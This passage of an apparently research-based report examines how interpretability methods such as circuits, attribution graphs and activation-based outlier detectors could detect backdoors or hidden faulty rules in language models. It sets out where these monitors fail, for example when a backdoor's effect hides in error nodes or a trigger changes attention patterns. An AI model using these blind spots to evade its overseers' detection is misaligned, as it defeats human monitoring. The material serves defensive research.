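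There may be no neutral replacement for an ablated activation. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries each character's position to the next component, and this information is the same for every input. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit if researchers replace its activation with zero, which destroys the information, but not if they use an activation from another input, which changes nothing. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers can't define the best circuit for a set of prompts without specifying the ablation.

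Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something similar in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because these activations are nearly the same for every question.

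A detector should therefore take its substitute values from trusted inputs. Suppose a backdoor works by changing those 12 neurons. A circuit found by zero ablation includes them, so they run on the real input and the circuit reproduces the backdoor's effect, leaving no residual. A circuit found with substitutes from other questions excludes them, so the test gives them their normal values and the circuit's output differs from the model's.

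Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict tests to the indirect-object circuit, and it failed all of them. It didn't match the model's performance prompt by prompt, the rest of the model kept some information about the task, and the circuit contained unnecessary connections. Removing about 20% of the circuit's connections had little effect on its faithfulness. The circuit was still significantly more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's connections.

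When Shi and colleagues ran the removal test by substituting activations from sentences with different names, removing the whole model oddly did less damage than removing only the circuit. This didn't happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a fixed ablation, more than one circuit may explain a network's behaviour on the trusted inputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. Larger networks had more valid explanations,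 while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. The researchers accept that language models might behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 by penalising the search for reusing connections it had already chosen. On the indirect-object task, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections with only 96 in common. Each circuit ranked the right name higher on every prompt, with every connection outside it set to zero. They also found a circuit with only three connections. None of the three was essential, because the search found another good circuit whichever one they removed.

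Chen and colleagues believe that several mechanisms operate side by side in the normal model. But their search selects connections that can do the task alone, and the model may not use them in the same way. Removing the smaller circuit leaves 1,193 of the larger one's connections and the rest of the network in place, but accuracy falls to about 46%, roughly chance. A group of connections' performance alone may therefore be weak evidence of what it does inside the model.

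Search settings can affect the resulting circuit as much as the model does. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that for the later-year task in a Llama model, changing both how the search combined scores across prompts and which substitutes it used produced an almost entirely different circuit. Its overlap with the typical circuit (shared connections divided by all connections in either) was 0.086.

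Yavuz also found alternatives at a much smaller scale. In three small models, overwriting 12 neurons could change the answer to a two-step question to its intermediate step, for example from "Scar" to "Simba" on a question about *The Lion King*. This worked for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it predicts behaviour and helps people control it. Such an explanation would be enough for a detector if equally good explanations agreed on every input, but tests on trusted inputs can't show that they agree on anomalies. If a backdoor uses connections found in only one of two equally good circuits, a detector built on that circuit may miss it while a detector built on the other catches it.

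An operator could run both circuits and flag an input whenever either one fails, similar to Christiano's rule of taking the lowest score. But each added circuit can raise the false alarm rate. If 20 circuits each flag 1% of normal inputs, together they could flag anywhere from 1% to 20% of them, depending on how much their flags overlap.

### When generality is a virtue

One argument for broad circuits is that a detector should handle new normal inputs, and a circuit that carries over to them raises fewer false alarms. Nainani and colleagues present their result as good news because the model reuses every head and connection instead of needing a new circuit for each prompt format.

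Bayat Makou and colleagues built 75 circuits for the copying task in Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections found only with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A detector that built a circuit for each input and flagged any unfamiliar structure would therefore raise false alarms on harmless rare words. Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits carried over between variants of the same task, and only seven of 136 pairs failed in both directions.

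Wu and colleagues found that even models trained to have few active connections used different circuits for different sentence templates. One of these models had only 3.7 million nonzero parameters out of 110 million.

The reply is right about the heads in GPT-2 but doesn't justify the published circuit's score. Generality helps a detector when the circuit's output follows the model's on new normal inputs, as it does on DoubleIO once the circuit includes the ten added connections. The published circuit kept choosing "Mary" with nearly the same confidence while the model's confidence fell. Its accuracy on the new prompts looks like generality, and only comparing its output with the model's reveals the mismatch.

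An operator also needs evidence that the circuit fails where it should, because the whole network, used as an explanation, carries over perfectly to every prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a check of this kind on small transformers they had trained to either copy from the prompt or use a memorised answer, depending on a cue in the prompt. They first confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components in six of the models. In those six, their tests detected differences in both the structure and the function of the circuits.

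DoubleIO prompts could serve the same purpose for the indirect-object circuit, if the operator considers them abnormal. If not, the operator can add the prompts to the trusted set and add the ten connections to the circuit. The detector will then stop reacting to a second "Mary", but it will also accept anything else that reaches the answer through those connections.

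## Attribution graphs in large language models: the parts left as error

A circuit that fits one set of prompts may not fit others, and widening it to cover them can let anomalies through. Another option is to explain the model's computation on each prompt separately. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that does this for large language models by building an attribution graph, a diagram of small, often interpretable parts with arrows showing how they contribute to one another. The graph also includes the computation those parts don't explain, so an operator can measure how incomplete each explanation is.

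### Building a graph for one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate a language model's MLPs. The transcoder is made of units called features, each of which responds to the model's state at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP at that layer and every later one. Training penalises both inaccurate imitation and the use of many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

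Many features have a recognisable meaning. When Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph includes features for Dallas, for Texas, for capitals and for answering "Austin". To build such a graph, the researchers go through five steps:

1. Swap the MLPs for the transcoder, which gives a "replacement model" with the original attention heads.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and record where each head attends. Keep these attention patterns fixed from then on.
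3. At each layer and token, subtract the transcoder's output from the real MLP's output, and add the difference back as an error node.
4. Calculate how much each node contributes to each later one. With the attention patterns fixed, the contributions simply add up.
5. Remove the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the answer.

No arrows lead into an error node, because nothing in the graph explains it. The error also differs for every prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes about the graphs it uses to study planning.

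After step 3, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original because the error nodes make up any difference between the two models. The match is therefore no evidence that the explanation is right. An operator who compared the two outputs would get a residual of zero on every prompt, including anomalous ones, just as with the explanation that "the whole network matters". An alarm has to use the replacement model without its error nodes, or measure how much of the answer comes from them.

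### Completeness and replacement scores

To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the arrows and scale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its arrows, and a node's influence on the answer is the total strength of all the paths between them. They then calculate two scores, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines clearly:

- The completeness score takes the share of each node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, and averages it over the graph, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the answer.
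- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that can be traced back to the words of the prompt without meeting an error node.

The replacement score can be lower than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. Suppose a word activates one feature, which activates a second, which produces the answer. The two features and the answer each get 80% of their input from the previous step and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is then 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. With the same share of error at each step, a longer path would have a lower replacement score.

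This is one reason for letting a feature contribute to many layers. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which ends in "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues compare their method with per-layer transcoders, whose features contribute to only one layer:

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

On another prompt, the average path from a word to the answer has 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoder. If each step kept the share given by the completeness score, paths of these lengths would give replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the values in the table.

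These figures are for single prompts, not averages, and the researchers show both "telephone" graphs after their default pruning. Pruning makes a graph easier to read but turns some of the explanation into error, since the scores count removed nodes as unexplained. For a prompt that ends in an acronym, the researchers report four levels of pruning:

| Share of influence kept when removing nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
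|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The short diagrams in Anthropic's papers leave out more still, including features the researchers consider necessary but boring, such as one for "this is a math problem". The researchers deliberately don't score these diagrams. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does score simplified graphs, and counts a feature as explained only if its method has sorted it into a group. A person reviewing an alarm can work with a pruned graph, but the detector should use the full one, because pruning would remove an unfamiliar mechanism with a small influence.

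### How often the method works

Without error nodes, the replacement model's most likely next token matches the original's on 50% of test prompts. This result is for the largest transcoder of an 18-layer research model and covers only prompts that the original model gets right with less than 80% confidence. The researchers excluded more confident predictions as too easy, so the match rate is probably higher on ordinary text.

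Attribution graphs are often uninformative. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and the researchers say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

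It can also be hard to tell whether the model lacks a mechanism or the transcoder lacks a feature for it. Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with that word. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. Similarly, when an operator sees no unfamiliar features on a prompt, the model may be using only familiar mechanisms, or the transcoder may have no features for the unfamiliar ones.

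Later in 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations reproduced many of the findings on smaller, openly available models. They reported that there are often too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

The features can also be misleading where they cover the computation. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time in the 18-layer model and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. They also made the same change to the internal states of the original model and the corrected replacement model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A high replacement score therefore means that features account for much of the replacement model's answer, but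 the original model may compute its answer differently.

### Alarms based on an incomplete graph

The simplest detector would flag any prompt on which the replacement model predicted a different next token from the original. It would flag half of the normal test prompts above. If one prompt in a thousand were anomalous, only about one flagged prompt in 500 would be anomalous, even if the detector caught every anomaly.

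An operator could instead flag prompts on which error nodes have an unusually large influence, but a high normal level of error makes a new mechanism harder to notice. Suppose error nodes supply 39% of the influence on a typical answer, which would mean a replacement score of 0.61. If a backdoor with no features of its own then supplied 15% of the influence, and everything else shrank in proportion, the error share would rise to 48%. If the error share were normally 5%, the same backdoor would raise it to 19%, almost four times the usual level. (These figures are this report's own calculations.) Whether a rise of 9 points stands out depends on how much the error share varies between normal prompts, as with the residuals of the indirect-object circuit.

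A backdoor's effect is likely to end up in the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the error to transcoders that are too small to have a feature for every concept in the model. A transcoder is unlikely to learn a feature for a trigger that is rare or absent in its training data. An operator couldn't distinguish the backdoor's effect from the ordinary error in those nodes.

A large error share can also occur when a model behaves as intended. In one example, a user asks Haiku for a program that searches files for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled letters and random capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. An alarm based on error would probably go off here. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the error to how unusual the text is. The alarm would then have detected an unusual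 input, as ordinary anomaly detection does, and it might also flag a harmless message with bad spelling.

Another option is to ignore the error and look for features that were never active on the trusted set. This runs into the problem of the billion rare mechanisms, because features are often very specific. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also tended to be less general in larger transcoders, so adding features reduces the error but makes a normal prompt more likely to activate one that was never active on the trusted set. In their own studies, the researchers deal with this by grouping related features by hand, but a monitor that runs on every prompt could not rely on that.

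None of these alarms would reliably detect an anomaly in the attention patterns, because the graph is computed with those patterns held fixed. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that Haiku answers "Sally" because "Sally" appears earlier. It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, though finding the right word to attend to is the main function of an induction head. If a hidden trigger made the heads attend to a different name, the graph could look equally ordinary, with that name in place of "Sally". The error nodes wouldn't help, because they only measure what the transcoder misses in the MLPs. The causal scrubbing test of induction heads can at least detect such a change, since it swaps the attention patterns.

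### Detecting mistakes in reasoning

Incomplete graphs can still carry useful information. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) used them to detect mistakes in the step-by-step reasoning of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model worked through logical expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a public set of school maths word problems. A larger Llama model labelled each step as correct or incorrect. For the logic and arithmetic problems, a program also labelled the steps, and the researchers kept only those where the two labels agreed.

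They trained per-layer transcoders, put them in place of the MLPs and built a graph for each reasoning step. The nodes they list are input tokens, active features and possible outputs, with no error nodes. They then summarised each graph as a set of numbers:

- overall statistics, such as the number of active features and the probability of the model's output
- the strength and influence of the features, and how many are active in each layer
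- the shape of the graph, such as how densely its nodes are connected

A classifier made of many small decision trees learned to predict from these numbers whether a step was correct. The table gives its AUROC on each kind of problem for each choice of training material. The last row gives the best of ten other methods, all of which used only the probabilities or scores the model gave to possible next tokens.

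| Training material | Logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Word problems | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best other method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

When trained and tested on the same kind of problem, the classifier beat all ten alternatives. Two of these were classifiers trained on the model's average internal activations during the step, and they scored only 0.53 to 0.56. So the graphs provided information that these averages did not. Most of that information seems to come from individual features. Removing the features' strength and influence from the arithmetic classifier's inputs lowered its AUROC to 0.88, while removing the shape of the graph lowered it only to 0.91.

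To catch 95% of mistakes, the classifier also has to flag 37% of correct arithmetic steps, 79% of correct logic steps and 80% of correct word-problem steps. In logic, only 0.2% of steps are mistakes, so about one in 400 flagged steps would be a real mistake.

The classifier also transferred poorly to other kinds of problem. A version trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on word problems, below the best method that doesn't use graphs. Two of the six transfers were worse than guessing. Training on all three kinds of problem restored most of the performance, but this helps only if an operator can collect examples of every kind of failure.

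The classifier learned from labelled mistakes, so the experiment provides limited evidence about anomaly detectors that have only trusted examples. Such detectors have to rely on deviation from those examples, which could be a poor guide here. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the numbers for each word-problem step to two dimensions and plotted them, the incorrect steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones. A detector that flagged the points farthest from the centre of that plot would flag correct steps and miss the mistakes. Two dimensions can hide differences that exist in the full set of numbers, so a detector trained only on correct steps might still work.

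A mistake is not necessarily a mechanistic anomaly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that many of the mistakes in their data are near misses, structurally similar to correct steps. A backdoor that sent the answer through an entirely different part of the model might fall well outside the normal range, but their data contain no such case.

The graphs also helped the researchers diagnose an error after the classifier flagged it. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. The researchers traced the mistake to an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model calculated 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They consider the method too computationally intensive for routine checking and present it as a research tool.

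### Better scores in 2026

Newer transcoders leave less of the influence on an answer to error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a public software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and on Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model. These replacement scores mean that about a fifth of the influence on an answer still comes from error nodes in these models. Training one of the Llama transcoders took 17 hours on a single machine with eight GPUs.

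*Cross-Layer TopK* limits the total number of features active on a token across all layers, instead of giving each layer a fixed number. With 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 compared with a fixed number per layer, but the replacement score was still only about 0.62. That score isn't directly comparable with the 0.8 above, because the scores depend on the model, the prompts and the number of active features.

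A better replacement score does not always mean a more accurate transcoder. In the same comparison, the design with the largest reconstruction error had the second-best replacement score because it kept 452 features active per token, which gave the graph more paths through features. In the joint replication, one change to per-layer transcoders made them match GPT-2's MLPs more closely without improving the replacement score. Further training brought the replacement model's output closer to the original's, also without improving the score.

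The replacement score can be perfect even when the graph explains nothing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from a model's own neurons, keeping only some of them active. With 10 to 100 active units per token, one published family of transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but another did not. If all the neurons stay active, the score is 1.0 because nothing is missing. An operator would have no error to monitor and would have to recognise an anomaly from its pattern of neurons, most of which also take part in unrelated computations.

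*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that accepts images and text. It trains transcoders for the model and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. It lists tokens, active features and outputs as the graph's nodes. A graph with only these nodes can show an operator which features contributed to an answer, but not how much of the answer the features leave unexplained.

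## Language models with a hidden second rule: detectors that use no explanation

An operator who cannot explain enough of a model's computation can try a detector that needs no circuit or transcoder. The detector records the model's internal states on trusted inputs and raises an alarm when a new input produces different ones. Johnston and colleagues tested many such detectors at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. They trained language models to follow a correct rule for some names and a faulty rule for others, then looked for signs of the switch in the models' internal states.

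### Alice answers correctly and Bob takes a shortcut

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* introduced the set-up. Every prompt contains a question with two possible answers and the name of a character. The model learns to answer correctly when the character is Alice and to apply a plausible but unreliable rule when the character is Bob. The rule differs from task to task.

| Task | Question | Bob's rule |
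|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Accept it if the first digit is one too high |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Check whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Check whether its longitude is above zero |
| Language inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Look for words such as "not" and "never" |
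| Sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? | Look for any word from a list of 2,000 positive words |
| SciQ (science questions) | Is this answer right? | Check whether the answer appears in the accompanying passage |

Bob is often right. For example, both characters say that Mumbai has more than 30,000 people, but Alice says so because it is true and Bob says so because Mumbai is in India.

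In the original experiments, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well just by noticing that the name was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contained only questions from the easiest quarter of each task, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained questions from the hardest quarter, with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. Normal test prompts differed from trusted ones in both name and difficulty, so a good detector had to ignore both differences and respond only to the change of rule.

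This made the problem harder. For a simple detector on Mistral 7B, the extra names improved the AUROC only on modular addition, and often reduced it a lot on the other tasks. The researchers also trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one for each task.

### What the detectors measure

Most of the detectors start from the activations at one layer, a list of thousands of numbers for each prompt. The plain distance between a new list and the average trusted list is a poor measure, because it treats a number that barely varies the same as one that varies all the time. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

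1. Run the model on the trusted prompts and record the activations at the chosen layer.
2. Calculate their average, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which contains how much each number varies and how much each pair of numbers varies together.
3. For a new prompt with activations x, calculate √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Suppose a layer had only two activations, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.8 units from the average. But the two activations nearly always rise and fall together, so (2, 2) is fairly ordinary and (2, −2) is very odd. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. (This example and the two below are made up for illustration.)

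The Mahalanobis distance works best when normal activations form a single cloud. The local outlier factor allows for several clouds by looking only at a prompt's neighbourhood. It finds the trusted examples nearest to the new prompt and takes the ratio of the density of trusted examples around those neighbours to the density around the new prompt. If the neighbours are 1 unit apart and the new prompt is 5 units away from them, the factor is about 5. If the neighbours are themselves 5 units apart, it is about 1, which counts as normal.

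Another detector uses a sparse autoencoder, the standard tool for the sparse dictionary learning described earlier. It counts the active features that were never active on the trusted set.

These scores describe the state a model is in. Attribution patching instead estimates which parts of the model affected its answer. Johnston and colleagues wanted to know how much the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits would change if they replaced an attention head's output with its average. Running the model again for every head would be slow, so they approximated the effect:

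estimated effect = (average output − actual output) · gradient

The gradient is how fast the logit difference changes as each number in the head's output changes. Suppose a head outputs (3, 1), its average output is (1, 2) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). Replacing the output with the average changes it by (−2, 1), so the estimated effect is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = −1.2. One run of the model and one backward pass give estimates for all the heads, though the estimates can be poor when the replacement is far from the real output. The detector then scores the list of estimated effects, instead of the activations, by Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor.

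### Nearly perfect on arithmetic, poor elsewhere

The table shows the average AUROC at telling hard Bob prompts from hard Alice prompts. All the detectors had only trusted examples to learn from. The activation and attribution rows use the local outlier factor, and the sparse-autoencoder row counts unfamiliar features. (The averages are original working from the paper's results for each task. The Mistral rows cover four arithmetic tasks and five others, and the Llama rows cover five of each.)

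| Model | Features | All tasks | Arithmetic | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Activations | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | Attribution | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activations | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attribution | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

On the nine tasks scored for both detectors, attribution averages 0.837 on Mistral and activations average 0.846. The paper reports a higher attribution average, 0.850, because that average includes a tenth task, squaring, which is missing from the activation average.

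Nearly every detector does well on arithmetic. An influence-based detector from Keenan and colleagues also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on an addition model, though on questions no harder than the trusted ones. On the other tasks, the Llama detectors perform close to chance.

Part of that failure arose because Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on hard questions in language inference, SciQ or hemisphere, so those tasks contained no anomaly to detect. Without those three tasks, the Llama averages rise to 0.84 for activations, 0.83 for attribution and 0.85 for the sparse autoencoder. But Llama did learn Bob's rule for population and sentiment, and the activation detector scored only 0.58 and 0.49 on them, while the sparse autoencoder scored 0.48 and 0.45. The researchers had trained the autoencoder on the original Llama model, not on the fine-tuned copies,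 so it may have had no feature for what fine-tuning added.

The detectors did not depend on Bob giving a different answer. On Mistral, the activation detector averaged 0.84 on questions where the two rules agree and 0.81 where they disagree. That is encouraging because an operator can't spot the agreeing cases by checking answers.

Access to the test prompts, even without labels, also helped. If the model processes many anomalies in the same unusual way, their activations increase the test data's variance in a direction where trusted data varies little. A detector that looks for such a direction averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Johnston and colleagues compare using test prompts this way to collecting odd behaviour over time and using it to improve the detector. An operator who has to catch an anomaly the first time it happens cannot do this.

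### What an AUROC means for an alarm

An AUROC of 0.85 sounds respectable, but an operator has to choose a threshold. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves with the same spread. The AUROC then fixes the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate is

detection rate = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so that Φ⁻¹(0.85) is the point on a standard bell curve with 85% of the curve below it. (The formula's use here and the figures that follow are original working.)

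| AUROC | Detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are genuine if one input in 1,000 is anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 0.85 | 19% | 1.9% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 4.8% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 6.7% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.74, about the Llama average for sparse-autoencoder features, would miss more than 90% of anomalies. Even one with an AUROC of 0.98 would miss more than 25%.

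Converting an average AUROC into a detection rate hides how much the detectors vary across tasks. For the activation detector on Mistral at a 1% false-alarm rate, the same formula gives a detection rate of about 98% on addition, subtraction and modular addition, 19% on hemisphere, 4% on sentiment, and 1% on language inference, which is no better than raising alarms at random. The average of the detection rates over all nine tasks is 54%, whereas converting the average AUROC gives 19%. But no single figure would help an operator who didn't know which kind of task the next anomaly would resemble.

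Real scores needn't follow bell curves. As with the indirect-object circuit, a few normal inputs with very high scores would lower the detection rate.

### Different scores, the same failures

Most of the detectors failed on the same tasks, so combining them would probably not solve this. Johnston and colleagues compared AUROCs across tasks and layers. The Mahalanobis distance's AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor on the same activations, and 0.99 with those of the sparse autoencoder's count of unfamiliar features. All three detectors depend on activations.

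In its report on the Llama results, EleutherAI traced this to how far apart the model's states are for the two kinds of name. The researchers measured the separation at each layer as

separation = (distance between the Alice and Bob averages)² ÷ total variance of the activations

A separation of 0.01 means the averages differ by only a tenth of the overall spread. In the paper, no detector did well when separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's separation was lower than Mistral's. An operator can't calculate separation beforehand, because the formula needs labelled anomalies. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that doesn't need them. The best one it reported, the variance of the model's output logits, explained only about a fifth of the variation in separation.

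A large separation doesn't prove that the detector has found a change of rule. Mistral barely learned Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the activation detector separated the two kinds of name almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The detector may have been responding to a representation of the name that had little effect on the answer. An operator interested in mechanisms would consider that a false alarm, even though it raises the AUROC.

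Attribution features gave somewhat different information from activations: the correlation between the Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on attribution features was 0.60. In several cases, activations did no better than chance while attribution did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common. The clearest example is language inference on Mistral, where attribution scored 0.957 and activations 0.513. On sentiment for Llama, a related method scored 0.74, against 0.49 for activations. That method trains a small classifier to predict the model's answer from trusted activations, then estimates how much ablating earlier heads would disrupt the classifier.

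However, simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't help. In an earlier EleutherAI report on Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.871 with activations alone. Joining the two lists of features before scoring gave 0.850, and averaging the two separate scores gave 0.843. The report's averages differ slightly from the paper's.

| Task | Activations | Attribution | Joined features | Averaged scores |
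|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Hemisphere | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

On these two tasks, combining activation and attribution features in one detector worked about as well as using activations alone, even where activations were useless. This is probably because a layer has thousands of activations but only a few dozen attention heads, so the activations outweigh the attribution features. Averaging the two detectors' scores kept attribution's advantage on language inference but lost much of activations' advantage on the hemisphere task. Choosing the right combination for each task would require knowing which detector to rely on, and that can't be determined from trusted examples alone.

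EleutherAI called the results discouraging and set the work aside. Llama was less quirky than Mistral, but it still clearly followed Bob's rule on some tasks where every detector did poorly. The researchers concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods would not reliably catch. They said they might return to the problem if they found a significantly new approach.

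### Attribution without a circuit

Attribution features are the closest of these methods to a mechanism-based signal, because they estimate what the answer depended on instead of what state the model was in. Their success on language inference gives some reason to look at mechanisms. But a list of estimated effects is not a circuit explanation, because it makes no claim about which heads should matter or what they should do. It also doesn't predict the model's answer, so it leaves no residual. A detector can flag that head 14 mattered more than usual even if nobody has explained why it usually matters less.

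The version of the features in the table above also leaves out much of the network, since it ablates only attention heads. In a separate test, EleutherAI swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts to find the connections responsible for the change of rule. On several tasks, a connection between the MLPs of two neighbouring late layers seemed to play a large part, and ablating attention heads could not have revealed it. An operator couldn't use this test as a detector, since it needs known anomalies to swap with.

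Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between a detector built on a circuit and one that uses no explanation, on the same model and with only trusted examples to learn from. Pai and colleagues criticised circuit research in 2023 for starting from features that researchers had already chosen, which an operator facing an unknown attack can't do, but they didn't test their alternative. The quirky addition models would suit such a comparison. Researchers could find the circuit for Alice's addition on easy sums, measure its residual on hard ones, and compare the resulting AUROC with those of the detectors above. Detectors that use activations already score close to 1 on addition, so a comparison on population or sentiment would reveal more, though circuits for those tasks would be harder to find.

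The closest experiments train detectors on labelled examples of both correct and faulty outputs. Zhao and colleagues' attribution-graph classifier detected reasoning mistakes better than classifiers trained on average activations, but its training data included many mistakes. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses a similar approach for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It finds that correct answers tend to have deeper and better connected attribution graphs, while the graphs of unfaithful answers tend to be fragmented, and trains a neural network to tell them apart by the shape of the graph. A detector trained only on correct answers would not learn which departures from the normal graph shape indicate an unfaithful answer.

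*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) offers the best evidence that knowing the mechanism helps when inputs change. It compares how well two kinds of features predict whether a model's answer is correct: features known to affect the answer and features that merely correlate with it. The features that affect the answer did significantly better on inputs unlike those used for fitting. Many other features predicted correctness on familiar inputs, but very few of them still did so on unfamiliar ones. The most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model's activations contain the intermediate values that the explanation requires. It performed best on eight of ten tasks with shifted inputs.

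The completeness of the explanation mattered here too. On knowledge questions, whose mechanism researchers don't fully know, a classifier trained on the causal features matched counterfactual simulation or beat it by 1–2% on familiar inputs. The study supports using explanations to defend against shifted inputs, but leaves open whether they would catch Bob, who often gets the right answer by the wrong rule.

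### Coverage returns with the trusted set

A detector that uses no explanation has no coverage figure, but its trusted set can still leave out part of the model's normal behaviour, as happened by accident in two of the tasks.

In the population task, questions about smaller cities count as harder. The easiest quarter of the questions covers the largest cities, all with more than 30,000 people, and the hardest quarter covers the smallest. Alice's correct answer is always "Yes" on the easy questions and "No" on the hard ones. In SciQ, more than 99% of the easy answers are true and more than 99% of the hard ones are false. In both tasks, the trusted set contains almost no examples of the model correctly answering "No", which is perfectly normal behavior. Johnston and colleagues hadn't intended this, but they kept the tasks to see how the detectors would perform under an extreme shift.

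The detectors performed badly on SciQ. The best one on Mistral reached only 0.64, although the activations for the two kinds of name were fairly far apart. The researchers suggest that the change in answers may be the cause. If every correct "No" looks unfamiliar, normal prompts can score as high as anomalous ones.

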